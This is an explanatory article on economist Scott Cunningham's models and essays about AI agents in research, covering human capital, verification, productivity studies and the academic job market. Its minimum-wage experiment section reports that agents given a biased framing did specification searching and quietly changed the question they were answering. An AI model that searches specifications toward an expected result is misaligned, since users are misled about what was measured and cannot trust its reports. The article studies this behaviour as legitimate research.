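# Scott Cunningham on generative AI, cognitive work and the labor market

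## How does Scott Cunningham model the effect of AI on cognitive work?

Scott Cunningham is an economist who holds the Ben H. Williams chair at Baylor University in Waco, Texas. He specializes in causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to tell whether one thing causes another or only happens alongside it, and wrote a widely read textbook on it, *Causal Inference: The Mixtape* (2021). His website lists mental health care, sex work, abortion, violence and drug policy among his research topics, and he now also studies artificial intelligence. He spent the 2025–26 academic year as a visiting professor at Harvard and also consults for Amazon. He had a literature degree and was working in market research when a Nobel lecture by Gary Becker won him over to economics, according to The Baylor Lariat's *From sex work to prisons, economic professor follows the questions* (2026). Becker did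 much to develop the theory of human capital, the skill and knowledge that people build up through time and attention, and Cunningham's later writing about AI relies heavily on that theory.

Cunningham's work with AI began in the classroom. In an interview that the Baylor podcast Professors Talk Pedagogy released in January 2024, he recalled that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had arrived midway through a course in which students from outside economics wrote an essay on each of four books. He saw at once that it threatened the essay assignments. Before teaching the course again, he spent a month talking with ChatGPT, which helped him build a new syllabus about machines, from the Industrial Revolution to AI, and their effects on prosperity and inequality. He also required students to have ChatGPT write for them, which professors had feared as a form of cheating. Every week students pasted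 a newspaper article into ChatGPT and had it write a summary and a critique with two sources. They then graded the result from one to five for accuracy, one to five for creativity, and up to two points for each source, with zero for a source that ChatGPT had made up.

Parts of the later theory already appear in that interview. Cunningham had thought of designing a lecture and making its slides as one job, until ChatGPT took over the slides and he saw that they were two. He described schooling as a production function, a rule that turns inputs into output, and pointed out that a child who sits in a classroom without making an effort learns nothing. When the host raised the prospect of AI replacing professors, he said he didn't see how anybody could know. He expected AI to be very good for education, but considered its effect on paid tutors a separate question.

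In November 2025 Cunningham began using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for work on a user's own files, and writing about it. The Baylor Lariat counted about 70 essays on AI agents within a year and reported that they had brought him invitations from the Federal Reserve, MIT and Harvard. The essays appear in his newsletter, *Scott's Mixtape Substack*, which has more than 19,000 subscribers. Most of them are about the practice of research. The formal model behind them dates from December 2025.

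### Substitutes, complements and isoquants

The model uses a few ideas from introductory economics, which baking bread can illustrate. Suppose a home baker can knead the dough for one loaf with ten minutes of handwork or five minutes in a mixer. Handwork and mixer time are substitutes because one can replace the other. They are perfect substitutes if the rate of exchange never changes, so that every minute in the mixer saves two minutes by hand. Five minutes by hand plus two and a half in the mixer would then also be enough for a loaf. An isoquant is a curve showing every combination of two inputs that yields the same output. For perfect substitutes, it is a straight line that touches both axes, which here are handwork and mixer time.

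The baker and the oven are complements. A better oven burns fewer loaves, which makes an hour of the baker's time worth more. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson also contrasted complements with substitutes when discussing AI and jobs in a report carried by NENC (2025), a group of New England public broadcasters. He said that a substitute makes the thing it replaces less valuable, while a complement makes the thing it is used with more valuable.

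A baker's feel for when dough is ready is an example of human capital. Bakers develop it by kneading, and one who uses a mixer for every loaf will slowly lose it.

### Production before and after AI

Cunningham calls the product of mental work "cognitive output". A unit of it can be a table of regression results, a poem or a finished paper. Its two inputs are human time (H) and machine time (M). In *Claude Code Changed How I Work (Part 2)* (December 2025), Cunningham compares how these inputs could combine before and after AI. The essay grew out of a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, according to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a reader's digest of Cunningham's newsletter.

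Before AI, a researcher could replace some of her own time with machine time, but never all of it. For most empirical economists, machine time was little more than the wait while a statistics program ran. A simple formula with this property, chosen here for its easy numbers, is Q = 2√(HM), where Q is output, H is hours of human time and M is hours of machine time. If H is zero, Q is zero no matter how long the machine runs. If human time costs $50 an hour and machine time $2, the cheapest way to make 100 units takes 10 human hours and 250 machine hours. If the price of machine time halves, human time drops to about 7 hours. It keeps dropping as machine time gets cheaper but never reaches zero.

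After AI, Cunningham writes the production function as

Q = aH + bM

where a is the number of units a person makes in an hour and b the number a machine makes. The isoquant is now a straight line, like the baker's, and the two kinds of time are perfect substitutes. Set H to zero and output is simply bM. In Cunningham's account this is new in history: cognitive output that takes no human time at all.

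Cunningham has called the old isoquant "concave", but the standard curve is convex to the origin, bowing inward toward the corner of the graph. The slip is easy to make because the production function behind the curve is quasi-concave, which means that a blend of two equally productive combinations of inputs yields at least as much as either one. The shape matters to the argument because, if the old isoquant had bulged outward, blending inputs would have been wasteful, and a cost-minimizing researcher would have used only one of them even before AI.

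Before AI, nothing could be produced without human time, which made it what economists call an essential input. Quasi-concavity doesn't imply this property, since the straight-line function is also weakly quasi-concave and allows output without human time. The core of Cunningham's claim is therefore that human time is no longer essential to production. This is easier to defend than perfect substitution, which also requires that machines replace human time at a constant rate, however much of each is used.

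### When human time falls to zero

Suppose an hour of human time costs w and an hour of machine time costs r. A person makes a units in an hour, so each unit costs w/a. Each unit from the machine costs r/b. Now take one human hour out of the job. That saves w and loses a units, and the machine needs a/b hours to replace them, at a cost of ra/b. The swap pays if ra/b is less than w. Dividing both sides by a gives the condition

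r/b < w/a

On a curved isoquant, each swap of human hours for AI makes the remaining hours harder to replace, so at some point the swapping stops. On a straight isoquant, AI replaces human hours at a constant rate. If the first swap lowers the cost, every later one does too, and the cheapest plan uses no human hours (H = 0), which economists call a corner solution.

If a person charges $50 an hour and makes one unit in that time, while a machine costs $2 an hour and makes four, a unit costs $50 from the person and $0.50 from the machine. Someone who cares only about cost would therefore use no human time.

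Perfect substitution leads to zero human time only at certain prices. If the inequality is reversed, machine time falls to zero instead, and if the costs are equal, any mix is equally good. In the example, the machine would have to cost more than $200 an hour before using the person became cheaper. Cunningham's case for the corner therefore depends on how AI companies charge. Under a subscription, the next hour of machine time costs the user almost nothing, so r is close to zero and the condition holds at any ordinary wage, even for a slow machine. The fee matters for a separate decision, whether to subscribe. At $200 a month, and with human time at $50 an hour, a subscription pays for itself once it saves four hours a month.

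Cunningham's practical conclusion holds even if the line is not exactly straight, as long as human and machine time replace each other easily and their prices differ greatly. For example, the function Q = (√H + √(4M))² is curved but still allows output without people. The first minutes of human time are extremely productive, so the cheapest mix always includes some. But at the same prices, the cheapest way to make 100 units takes 24.5 machine hours and only about 35 seconds of human time. Cunningham treats the straight line as a simplification and speaks of researchers going as close to the all-machine corner as they can.

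It is harder to say which tasks fit this description. Cunningham's December 2025 model covers producing work such as a regression table, but not deciding that the table is worth making or checking whether it is right. He later said that AI agents are not perfect substitutes for people in checking.

### Attention, human capital and the danger zone

Up to this point AI looks like a pure saving. Cunningham's worry is about a second thing that the human hours used to produce. He sets it out as a chain:

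time → attention → human capital → output

A researcher who spent three weeks writing the code for a paper also came to understand the data and the method better, which helped with the next paper. With AI, a person can go directly from machine to output and skip the two middle links. Cunningham thinks AI differs from calculators and statistical software because it can handle a whole workflow, while those tools took over only routine pieces. In March 2026, he wrote in *Claude Code 33* that learning, like building muscle, takes resistance, and that nobody can download a skill.

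The cheapest choice for each task may therefore be expensive over a lifetime. If v is the value of the skill that an hour of work leaves behind, the true cost of the hour is w − v. When a machine delivers a unit for $0.50, a person whose time costs $50 an hour should do the work by hand only if v is above $49.50. That is hard to believe for a professor making a thousandth regression table, but it may well be true for a first-year doctoral student, whose time also costs less.

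Cunningham divides the possible outcomes into two zones. In the "productivity zone," people maintain their own hours and AI increases their output. In the "danger zone," they cut their hours below a threshold, which he writes as H-bar, and output falls below its pre-AI level despite the better technology.

The equation Q = aH + bM cannot produce this result when machine time is cheap, because a few more machine hours make up for any output lost when a person works less. The danger zone arises only if output also depends on human capital and human capital fades without use.

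An invented example shows the effect of this assumption. A researcher used to work 40 hours a week and make 40 units. She now also runs a machine for 40 hours a week, which yields 160 usable units if her skill stays at its old level. If her skill halves, the machine's usable output halves too, because she chooses worse tasks and misses more failures. In this example, her long-run skill is proportional to the hours she works. If she keeps working 40 hours, she and the machine make 200 units a week. At 20 hours they make 100, still well above the original 40. At 8 hours they make 40, the same as she made without the machine, so 8 hours is her H-bar, and below it she is in the danger zone.

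She might not notice for a long time. Say she stops working on the material and her skill fades by 10 percent a month. At first she gets 160 units a week, four times her old output, with no effort. Her output doesn't fall below its old level of 40 until the fourteenth month, and by then she has lost most of the skill she would need to restore it.

The size of the danger zone depends on the machine. Doubling the machine's productivity lowers the threshold in this example from 8 hours to about 4.5. The zone exists only if the value of the machine's output depends on the user's skill, which can't be determined from the algebra. If the value doesn't depend on skill, Q = aH + bM is the complete model. A researcher who foresaw the loss would stay above her threshold, so people fall below it only if they misjudge how fast they are losing skill or answer to someone who rewards this month's output.

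The two parts of Cunningham's argument are in tension. In the long run, the researcher in the example produces nothing at zero hours, so human time is essential and her long-run isoquant is curved, much like the old one. The straight isoquant is consistent with the danger zone only if it describes a single task and the curved one describes a career. On that reading, the model is coherent, and "perfect substitutes" applies only to the short run.

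### Why an agent might be better than a chatbot

Cunningham was uneasy about AI's effect on attention before he had a model of it. *Claude Code Changed How I Work (Part 1)* (December 2025) describes "vibe coding" with a chatbot, in which a researcher asks for code, copies it into a statistics program, and copies the error message back. This cuts the time spent on the task so much that the researcher no longer learns from it, which he calls the "attention problem". Claude Code instead works inside the project folder, where it reads the files, runs the scripts, detects and corrects errors, and runs the scripts again. It also keeps a standing file of notes, so the user doesn't have to explain the project again in every session.

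Cunningham suggested in Part 2 that using an agent that acts by itself might keep the human mentally engaged for longer, even though the agent takes over the copying too. Someone has to direct the agent, watch it and check what it has done, and those jobs demand attention in a way that moving text between two windows does not.

This is plausible for someone who does supervise, but the tool doesn't require it. When people had to copy and paste the code, they at least saw it. In the model, an agent raises b and needs fewer human minutes per unit than a chatbot does, so it strengthens the pull toward the corner.

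Cunningham's later essays are more guarded. *Claude Code 21*, from February 2026, describes three ways researchers could use their time. The best was to spend as much time on research as before, with AI's help. Spending less time while still gaining knowledge was acceptable. The worst was to automate so much that the researcher became a "button pusher". All three are open to users of the same agent. By June, in *Personal Learnings*, he was writing about scripts that had never made it onto paper and data samples that had changed without his noticing, and was designing a routine of checklists and progress reports to avoid what he now called the "depreciation trap". This is one man's experience, but supervision did not come automatically even to someone who was an expert in the methods he was using and had been thinking about attention from the start.

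## Why does Cunningham think expertise still matters when AI does the work?

Cunningham's model of human and machine time leaves out verification, or checking that a piece of work is correct and is what its author intended. He was writing about verification by February 2026 and returned to it throughout the spring. In *Claude Code 56*, from July, Cunningham (2026) argued that researchers used to learn whether their work was right by making it, and that AI agents have separated the two.

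A researcher who writes all her own code knows which script produced which table, and she has looked at the data often enough to notice a strange number. Cunningham compares this to a chef who can tell from a bread roll's color whether it is good but could hardly explain how. When an agent writes the code, the researcher gets the table without that familiarity. She then has to check the table deliberately, and Cunningham (2026) pointed out in *Claude Code 45* that this takes both time and skill. People who use an agent to save time rarely want to spend it reading the agent's code, and their skill fades if they stop practicing.

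Heads of large research labs have long judged work that their assistants did. Cunningham's example is the economist Raj Chetty, who he guesses no longer writes code himself. Cunningham thinks such people can judge the work because they did it themselves for years before they managed it. They also have assistants who know the code and can answer questions about it. A researcher working alone with an agent may have neither advantage.

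### More output and more errors

Cunningham's diagrams compare the marginal cost of cognitive output, the cost of producing one more unit, with a demand curve, which shows how much each additional unit is worth. People keep producing until the next unit is worth less than it costs. When AI agents cut the cost almost to zero, people gain in two ways. They save on work they would have done anyway, which Cunningham labels "Old work, now nearly free", and they do new work that was not worth its cost before.

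Suppose a research group makes 100 units at a cost of $50 each, and further units are worth steadily less, down to nothing at the 500th. If the cost per unit falls to almost zero, the group saves about $5,000 on the first 100 units and makes 400 more, worth about $10,000 in total.

New work is the hardest to check, because people use agents to go beyond what they know. Cunningham imagines a doctoral student trained in data analysis who starts proving theorems in game theory. In *Claude Code 29*, he describes an experiment closer to his own expertise, in which an agent wrote a complete paper on marijuana legalization and labor markets in about three and a half hours while he watched Netflix. He found a bug in how the agent combined its estimates, and credited his twenty years of experience for spotting it.

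Total errors equal the number of units multiplied by the error rate, so they can rise even when agents make fewer mistakes per unit. The invented figures below show this. They also show the human hours needed if a unit used to take one hour to make and now takes 0.2 hours to check.

| | Units | Error rate | Errors | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 10% | 10 | 100 |
| Output doubles | 200 | 4% | 8 | 40 |
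| Output rises fivefold | 500 | 4% | 20 | 100 |

At a 4 percent error rate, total errors exceed their old level once output passes 250 units. Whether output rises that far depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly output responds to a fall in its cost. (Cunningham calls it the elasticity of supply, but in his diagram output moves along the demand curve.) He expects a large response in the long run, because producers rarely keep making the same amount once they can change all their inputs. He has no measured elasticity to support this forecast.

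A higher total number of errors can still be worth accepting. The 500 units include 480 correct ones, up from 90, and a unit picked at random is less likely to be wrong. In the research group's case, the ten extra errors would have to do an average of $1,500 of damage each to cancel the $15,000 gain. The damage from a faulty regression could range from nothing, if nobody reads it, to far more than $1,500, if it influences a law.

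On the table's figures, demand for human labor time also falls unless output rises more than fivefold, and the cost of checking makes such a rise less likely. At $50 an hour, 0.2 hours of checking costs $10 per unit, so the research group would stop at 420 units and use 84 human hours, fewer than the original 100. It would produce 500 units only if it skipped the checks.

### The minimum-wage experiment

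Economists have argued for decades over whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and respectable papers support both sides. Cunningham used that disagreement to see whether a hint about the expected answer would change how agents did their research.

Cunningham gave 300 agents the same data on employment and minimum wages in US states and told them to estimate the effect of minimum wages on employment using their own judgment. All of them read a summary of a guide he had co-written to difference-in-differences, a method that takes the change in employment in states that raised their minimum wage and subtracts the change over the same period in states that did not. One group read only this summary. A second group also read a short account of the literature, with four papers, that pointed to job losses. The third read the summary and an account of the same length, also with four papers,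 that pointed to no effect.

The agents worked in two waves of 150, with 50 from each group. In the first wave Cunningham allowed only the Callaway–Sant'Anna estimator, a recent form of difference-in-differences. It never uses states that have already raised their minimum wage as the comparison, and it records whether a state raised its minimum wage but not by how much. All 150 agents used it, and 97 percent studied teenage employment. The three groups' estimates were distributed similarly.

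For the second wave he also allowed two other methods. One was two-way fixed effects, an older kind of regression that the guide warned against because it can compare states with others that have already had an increase. It can also use the size of the minimum wage and span years in which a federal increase reached every state. The agents primed to expect job losses chose this method about 24 percentage points more often than the others. By Cunningham's count, more than two-thirds of that group replaced the yes-or-no measure with the size of the minimum wage, and no agent in the other groups did. The average period studied grew from 17.1 years in the first wave to 21.6 among agents who switched to the older method.

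The agents' estimates became more negative in the second wave. After Cunningham dropped one outlier, only 3 of 49 negatively primed agents in the first wave had found a statistically significant effect, compared with almost half in the second. He then compared the old and new estimators over the same periods and got nearly the same results, so he attributed the shift to the longer periods and the new measure.

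Those two choices change the question, because the effect of any increase between 2010 and 2019 is a different quantity from the effect of each extra dollar since 1995. Both answers can be right, but someone who reads only the final number cannot tell that an agent has replaced one question with the other. Cunningham also had another language model score how certain each agent's write-up sounded that the effect was negative. The negatively primed agents sounded more certain even in the first wave, when their estimates were similar to the other agents'.

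In April, Cunningham wrote that he did not know why the agents had switched, and that this was not p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until its result counts as statistically significant. A student at MIT then told him that Claude Code keeps a log of each session, including abandoned work. In the logs he found agents that ran a model, checked the estimate and wrote that they would try another model because the effect was not as expected. He reported this as specification searching in *Claude Code 50* (May 2026), according to Personal Learnings.

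The experiment is strong evidence that a few sentences of background can alter an agent's methods, because the groups' instructions differed in nothing else. It covers one agent and one topic, so the size of the effect may differ for other agents and topics. It also suggests a remedy, since a rule about which estimator to use kept the groups from diverging in the first wave, while a written warning in the second did not. This result fits the title of Cunningham's July post about a talk by the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, *Prose is not constraints*. Cunningham now advises researchers to write down exactly which effect they want to measure before an agent starts. That takes expertise too, because the person writing the rule has to know in advance which choices matter.

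### Errors caught and missed

Two of Cunningham's debugging stories involve the same estimator, one he has taught for years. In one story, from March 2026, he asked Claude Code to audit old code for a study of individual workers. The agent reported that a standard program had wrongly classed a treated group as never treated. Cunningham doubted this because he knew that two calculations which disagreed should have matched. He had the agent simplify the problem until it could work out the effect by hand. The agent then found that it had compared the two groups' averages without subtracting the earlier difference between them.

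In a hypothetical example, employment falls from 40 to 38 percent in a state that raises its minimum wage and from 35 to 34 percent in one that doesn't. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of minus 1 percentage point. Subtracting only the later figures, as the agent did, gives plus 4.

In *Claude Code 53*, from June, Cunningham described getting blank results on a new computer. He knew the estimator needed little more than four averages and three subtractions, and he had the data to compute them. He spent four hours on the problem with two Claude sessions, which proposed one wrong explanation after another and seemed to accept each one. The next morning he remembered that the package existed in two versions and that he had probably installed the wrong one. Anyone could have noticed the blanks, but he needed his expertise to reject the explanations, and even then the problem took him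 half a day.

He did not catch every error himself. For *Claude Code 35*, which Digital Humanities Now (2026) reposted, he analyzed 651 papers that AI agents had written without human guidance at the Social Catalyst Lab, and he concluded that they showed p-hacking because their t-statistics clustered at 2. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and results start to count as significant at values around 2, so an unexplained cluster there is suspicious.

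A reader's question led Cunningham to withdraw the claim three days later. He had calculated the t-statistics from rounded numbers. An estimate printed as 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives exactly 2, but the unrounded figures could give anything from about 1 to 5. Personal Learnings reports that his measure of bunching fell from 1.52 to 1.02 when he dropped the exact 2s; a value of 1 would mean no bunching. He has not withdrawn the separate finding of specification searching in the minimum-wage experiment.

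Researchers who write their own code can also miss errors. In *Which research mistakes matter for human capital?*, a post from late July, Cunningham recalled a mistake in code he wrote for his first empirical paper. He found it only after a journal had asked for revisions. The paper's main result disappeared when he corrected the error, and he never resubmitted. An AI agent might have caught it early. But the episode taught him to organize his files and to distrust results he liked, and he could not decide whether he would want a machine to prevent such mistakes.

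That memory weakens the July argument somewhat, since he did the work himself and still did not see that it was wrong. The debugging stories are also a selected sample, because he can describe only the errors that he or someone else noticed.

### Do experts succeed more often with agents?

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), from Claude Code's maker Anthropic, provides much more evidence, covering about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, from novice to expert. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it.

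Novices reached "verified success" in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Success counted as verified if the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4 percent of the time and experts 15 percent. Novices abandoned 19 percent of these sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5 to 7 percent. Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other jobs.

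These figures support Cunningham's view that an AI agent is more useful to someone who knows the subject. They do not conflict with studies in which novices gain most from AI, because those studies compare people with and without the tool. But most of the difference is between novices and intermediate users. Most of the benefit therefore comes with a working knowledge of the subject, which is less expertise than Cunningham has from years of teaching one estimator.

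The model rated users' expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions with similar tasks and values, but this does not remove the problem. The measure of success also misses the errors that worry Cunningham most. If an agent changes the question without telling the user and the user is pleased with the answer, the session counts as a success.

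### Could AI do the checking too?

The main objection to Cunningham's argument is that agents may take over verification as well. Software companies are already trying this. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that reviewing code became the bottleneck at Anthropic once agents sped up writing it, and that the company gave the reviewing to a team of Claude instances. In economics, *My Claude Code Setup* describes a workflow with 18 specialized agents, some of which repeatedly criticize and fix drafts until they find nothing more to change. If the work scores too low, the system stops and asks the user whether to go ahead.

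Cunningham limits his claim to the present, and he delegates part of the checking to agents. In *Claude Code Part 12*, he recommends constantly asking for figures, because a picture can reveal errors that are easy to miss in a table. He also has a separate session audit the work like a hostile referee, and has agents repeat the analysis in three statistical languages, R, Python and Stata. If all three programs give the same answer to several digits, he treats that as good evidence that the code is right.

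This works if mistakes in one language are independent of mistakes in the others. If each version has a 5 percent chance of containing a certain error, the chance that all three contain it is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. But suppose that in 2 percent of projects the agent misunderstands what it should calculate and writes the same mistake into all three programs, so that their results agree. The risk of a shared error is then at least 1 in 50, and adding a fourth language would not lower it. The mistake from March, a misunderstanding of difference-in-differences, could easily have passed this test.

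Cunningham's audits show other limits. Personal Learnings reports that when he had six packages estimate the same effect from the same data, the answers ranged from 0 to 2.38 because the packages handled control variables differently. A spread that wide shows that something needs attention, but a person still has to decide which answer to believe. In another test, 15 agents agreed on every structural choice and differed only in their control variables. They may have agreed because the choices were right, or only because copies of one model tend to make the same choices.

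Cunningham has also appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do what it is relatively better at. An agent can be better than a person at both making and checking work, but it can't have the comparative advantage in both. That leaves people something to specialize in, but it doesn't determine how much they are paid. If an agent could check a table reliably for a few cents, hardly anyone would hire an economist at $50 an hour to do it.

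So the objection depends on how reliably machines can check work, which varies greatly by field. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so nobody has to follow the argument to know that it holds. People still need to confirm that the formal statement means what was intended, but that is usually a far smaller job than checking the proof.

Empirical economics is only partly like this. A machine can confirm that code runs and that the algebra behind an estimator is valid. But there is no equivalent of Lean to check whether two groups of states would have followed the same path without a new law, or whether an agent measured the effect its user cared about. Cunningham's argument is strongest for those judgments and weakest for the coding errors that take up much of a researcher's day.

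Cunningham expects researchers to face harsh penalties for their agents' mistakes. He bases this on Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which the best penalty rises as the chance of detection falls. If an error does $1,000 of harm and others catch one in ten such errors, the penalty has to be $10,000 for the expected penalty to equal the harm. The threat gives researchers a reason to check more carefully or use agents less, but it doesn't help those who have lost the skill to recognize a mistake.

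## What does Cunningham conclude from productivity studies about academic and analyst jobs?

Cunningham makes his main argument about careers in *Claude Code 17: The Zero Profit Condition Is Coming* (February 2026). He predicts that researchers who gain an edge by using Claude Code early will lose that edge, but argues that they should use the tool anyway.

### Why early users lose their advantage

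Under the zero-profit condition, competition removes the extra return from anything others are free to copy. If a bakery makes unusual profits with a new oven, other bakeries buy the same oven, bread gets cheaper and the extra profit disappears. Cunningham's own example is accountants who learned VisiCalc or Lotus 1-2-3, two early spreadsheet programs, and had an advantage until everyone else learned them too. The general standard of work stayed higher afterward. Cunningham expects the same in research, along with some new kinds of error.

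Cunningham argues for adopting early because someone who pays for an agent and gets little from it loses some money and time, while someone who holds out as everyone else adopts falls behind. Holdouts may also lose good ideas to others, since an idea that is easy to carry out won't stay available for long. "There is no scenario in which I am not paying for Max," he concludes, referring to Anthropic's $200-a-month subscription.

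The advantage could last a while. In another February essay, summarized by Personal Learnings, Cunningham gave several reasons why professors are slow to adopt agents. They can't judge an agent's value until they have used one, many find the idea repugnant, the best subscriptions are expensive, and universities worry about security. The argument also applies only to what others can copy, which includes a subscription but not twenty years of experience.

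### Three productivity studies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the least encouraging of the studies Cunningham uses. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced developers who were working on open-source software they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. Cunningham reports these figures correctly, and says the 39-point gap between the developers' estimate and the measured result should make early adopters uncomfortable.

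The slowdown that METR found has probably ended. METR began another experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, and described the results in February 2026, the month of Cunningham's essay. Developers who had also been in the original trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR thought they probably understated the time saved, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. It concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. The warning about self-assessment still applies, including to Cunningham, since much of his evidence that agents save time is his own impression.

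Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,200 customer-support workers in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). The workers' employer introduced an AI assistant that read each customer chat and suggested replies, which workers could use or ignore. Workers got access at different times, so the researchers could compare changes among those who had the assistant with changes among those still waiting. Cunningham says productivity rose by 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novices. Those figures match the 2023 working paper, though the 34 percent there covers both novice and low-skilled workers. The average in the published article is 15 percent. The most experienced and skilled workers got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

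The third study, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues (2023), involved 758 people at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks such as developing an idea for a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 finished about 12 percent more tasks, worked about 25 percent faster and produced better answers. Those who had scored below average on an earlier task improved their scores by 43 percent, compared with 17 percent for the rest. Cunningham's 43 percent figure is correct, but it measures quality, not output per hour. Some of the difference between the groups may be chance, because people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next.

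The researchers also gave consultants a business problem designed to be too hard for GPT-4. About 84 percent of those without AI solved it, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI. The researchers called the boundary between what AI does well and badly a "jagged frontier", because two tasks that look equally hard can fall on opposite sides of it.

### Do graduate students gain the most?

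Cunningham concludes from these studies that the least experienced people gain the most from AI, so graduate students are among those it could help most. They also need the help because jobs are scarce. He reported that postings on Job Openings for Economists, the profession's main listing service, were down 50 percent, that the Federal Reserve had posted no jobs, and that about 1,400 new PhDs were competing for about 400 tenure-track positions.

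Other figures broadly support him, though the 50 percent figure seems to describe academic jobs over several years. The journalist Soumaya Keynes, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Soumaya Keynes on the bleak labor market for economists* (2026), wrote that full-time academic postings in the US halved between 2019 and 2025. Marginal Revolution's *Economics job market update* (2025) includes one-year changes given by the economist John List. The newsletter writer Chris Brunet (2025) counted permanent academic openings, and the American Economic Association (2025) asked departments about their hiring.

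| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time US academic postings (Keynes) | 2019 to 2025 | about −50% |
| Full-time US academic postings (List) | 2024 to 2025 | −33% |
| Federal government postings (List) | 2024 to 2025 | −71% |
| All postings (List) | 2024 to 2025 | −20% |
| Permanent academic openings, from 631 to about 400 (Brunet) | 2022 to 2025 | about −35% |
| Assistant professors hired per department, from 0.81 to a planned 0.52 (American Economic Association) | 2023–24 to 2025–26 | −36% |

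About 90 percent of new PhDs looking for jobs in 2025–26 still found one (91.2 percent of men and 87.5 percent of women), according to the University of Arkansas' *2026-2027 New PhD Labor Market Survey Report*. Of those who found jobs, 56.7 percent went to academic institutions. These figures depend on which departments replied, and some of the academic jobs may not be tenure-track.

AI probably did little to start the decline. The economist Marc Bellemare pointed out in *One Important Thing Lost in Discussions of the Terrible, Horrible, No Good* that the market had been getting worse for about six years, apart from an uptick in 2022, and that few people used AI tools before 2024. He suspects that good careers attracted too many students, who took five to seven years to reach the market. He also thinks that applied economists have neglected economic theory and now compete with cheaper social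 scientists who know the same statistical methods. Agents would make that second problem worse, because they can now write the code for difference-in-differences, one of the methods he has in mind, in minutes.

In a market like this, higher productivity for every student doesn't produce more jobs. With 1,400 candidates for 400 positions, the average chance of getting one is 29 percent. Suppose 100 students adopt an agent early and it doubles their chance to 57 percent. They take 57 of the jobs, and the other 1,300 students have a 26 percent chance. Once everyone has the agent, the average returns to 29 percent, but any student who stopped paying for it would fall behind.

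Cunningham wants departments to include subscriptions in their PhD funding. At $2,400 a year, a subscription costs less than one conference trip. He also wants Anthropic to charge students less. If a student would pay $50 a month and serving her costs the company $30, both gain from a student price of $40, while at $200 she doesn't subscribe. Departments have good reason to pay if agents improve students' research or save them time. Better job placement is a weaker reason, since one department's gain is mostly another's loss.

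### Can novices gain most if experts catch the errors?

As with the Claude Code sessions, experts may still be needed even when AI produces large gains for novices. Suppose that without AI, a novice gets 10 of 100 problems right and an expert gets 60, and that with AI, the novice gets 30 and the expert gets 70. The novice gains twice as much as the expert but still gets 70 problems wrong.

The gains for support workers may not carry over to research. Their assistant drew on earlier chats, including those of the company's best workers, and customers soon told them if an answer failed. A doctoral student asking a new question has no such stock of good answers, and she may not learn of a mistake until a referee finds it years later. She can be more like the consultants who trusted GPT-4 on a problem it wasn't suited to. Cunningham's two claims are consistent if agents help students most with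 familiar work, such as cleaning data or making slides, and someone more experienced checks the rest.

The support study also gives some reason to worry less about the danger zone, in which people lose so much skill that their output falls. When the assistant went down, workers who had been using it still did better than before they had it, which suggests they had learned from its replies. But those workers read each suggestion before sending it. A student who lets an agent run for three hours and looks only at the final table gets much less practice.

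### More papers for the same journals

An economist's career depends heavily on publishing in good journals, and AI agents don't create more space in them. In *Claude Code 27* (March 2026), Cunningham estimated that about 12,000 research-active economists make 39,000 submissions a year to 87 journals, which have room for about 3,800 papers. He considered what would happen if each economist went from three submissions a year to ten. The added cost per economist would be about $3,200, roughly the price of a subscription plus seven submission fees. Big Muddy Blog's *The productivity shock coming to academic publishing* (2026) quotes him as putting the average fee at $112.

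This is a bargain for an economist who acts alone. At today's average acceptance rate of just under 10 percent, three submissions yield 0.29 accepted papers a year, and ten equally good ones yield 0.97. If everyone does the same, submissions rise to 130,000 and the acceptance rate falls to 2.9 percent. Each economist is then back at 0.29 papers, but together they spend an extra $38 million a year. Cunningham calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

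He expects submissions to rise even further, perhaps fivefold, because economists who now publish little would also submit more. Some of the journal space would go to these economists, and an economist with ten submissions would then publish only about 0.19 papers a year. Referees are also in short supply. Editors now reject about half of submissions without sending them to referees (desk rejection). If submissions rose fivefold and referees handled no more papers than before, editors would have to desk-reject 90 percent.

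In *Claude Code 32*, also from March, Cunningham applied Little's law, under which the number of papers under review equals the number arriving per month times the average number of months each one waits. If 1,000 papers arrive each month and each takes six months, 6,000 are under review. At 5,000 a month, that number would grow to 30,000, and journals would have to cut the average wait to about 36 days to keep it at 6,000. Journals were under pressure before AI, and he cites work by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna showing that submissions doubled and acceptance rates halved between 1990 and 2012.

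Cunningham's essays differ on how AI affects quality. The spreadsheet analogy implies that the average paper gets better, and in *Claude Code 32* he expected AI papers to be more numerous and better. But *Claude Code 27* draws on a study by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel of books on Amazon, where the number of new titles tripled after ChatGPT's release and average quality fell. Existing papers can improve even as the average falls. If agents raise 100 existing papers from a quality score of 50 to 60, but also add 400 papers that score 40, the average falls from 50 to 44. Readers still gain from the better papers if they can find them.

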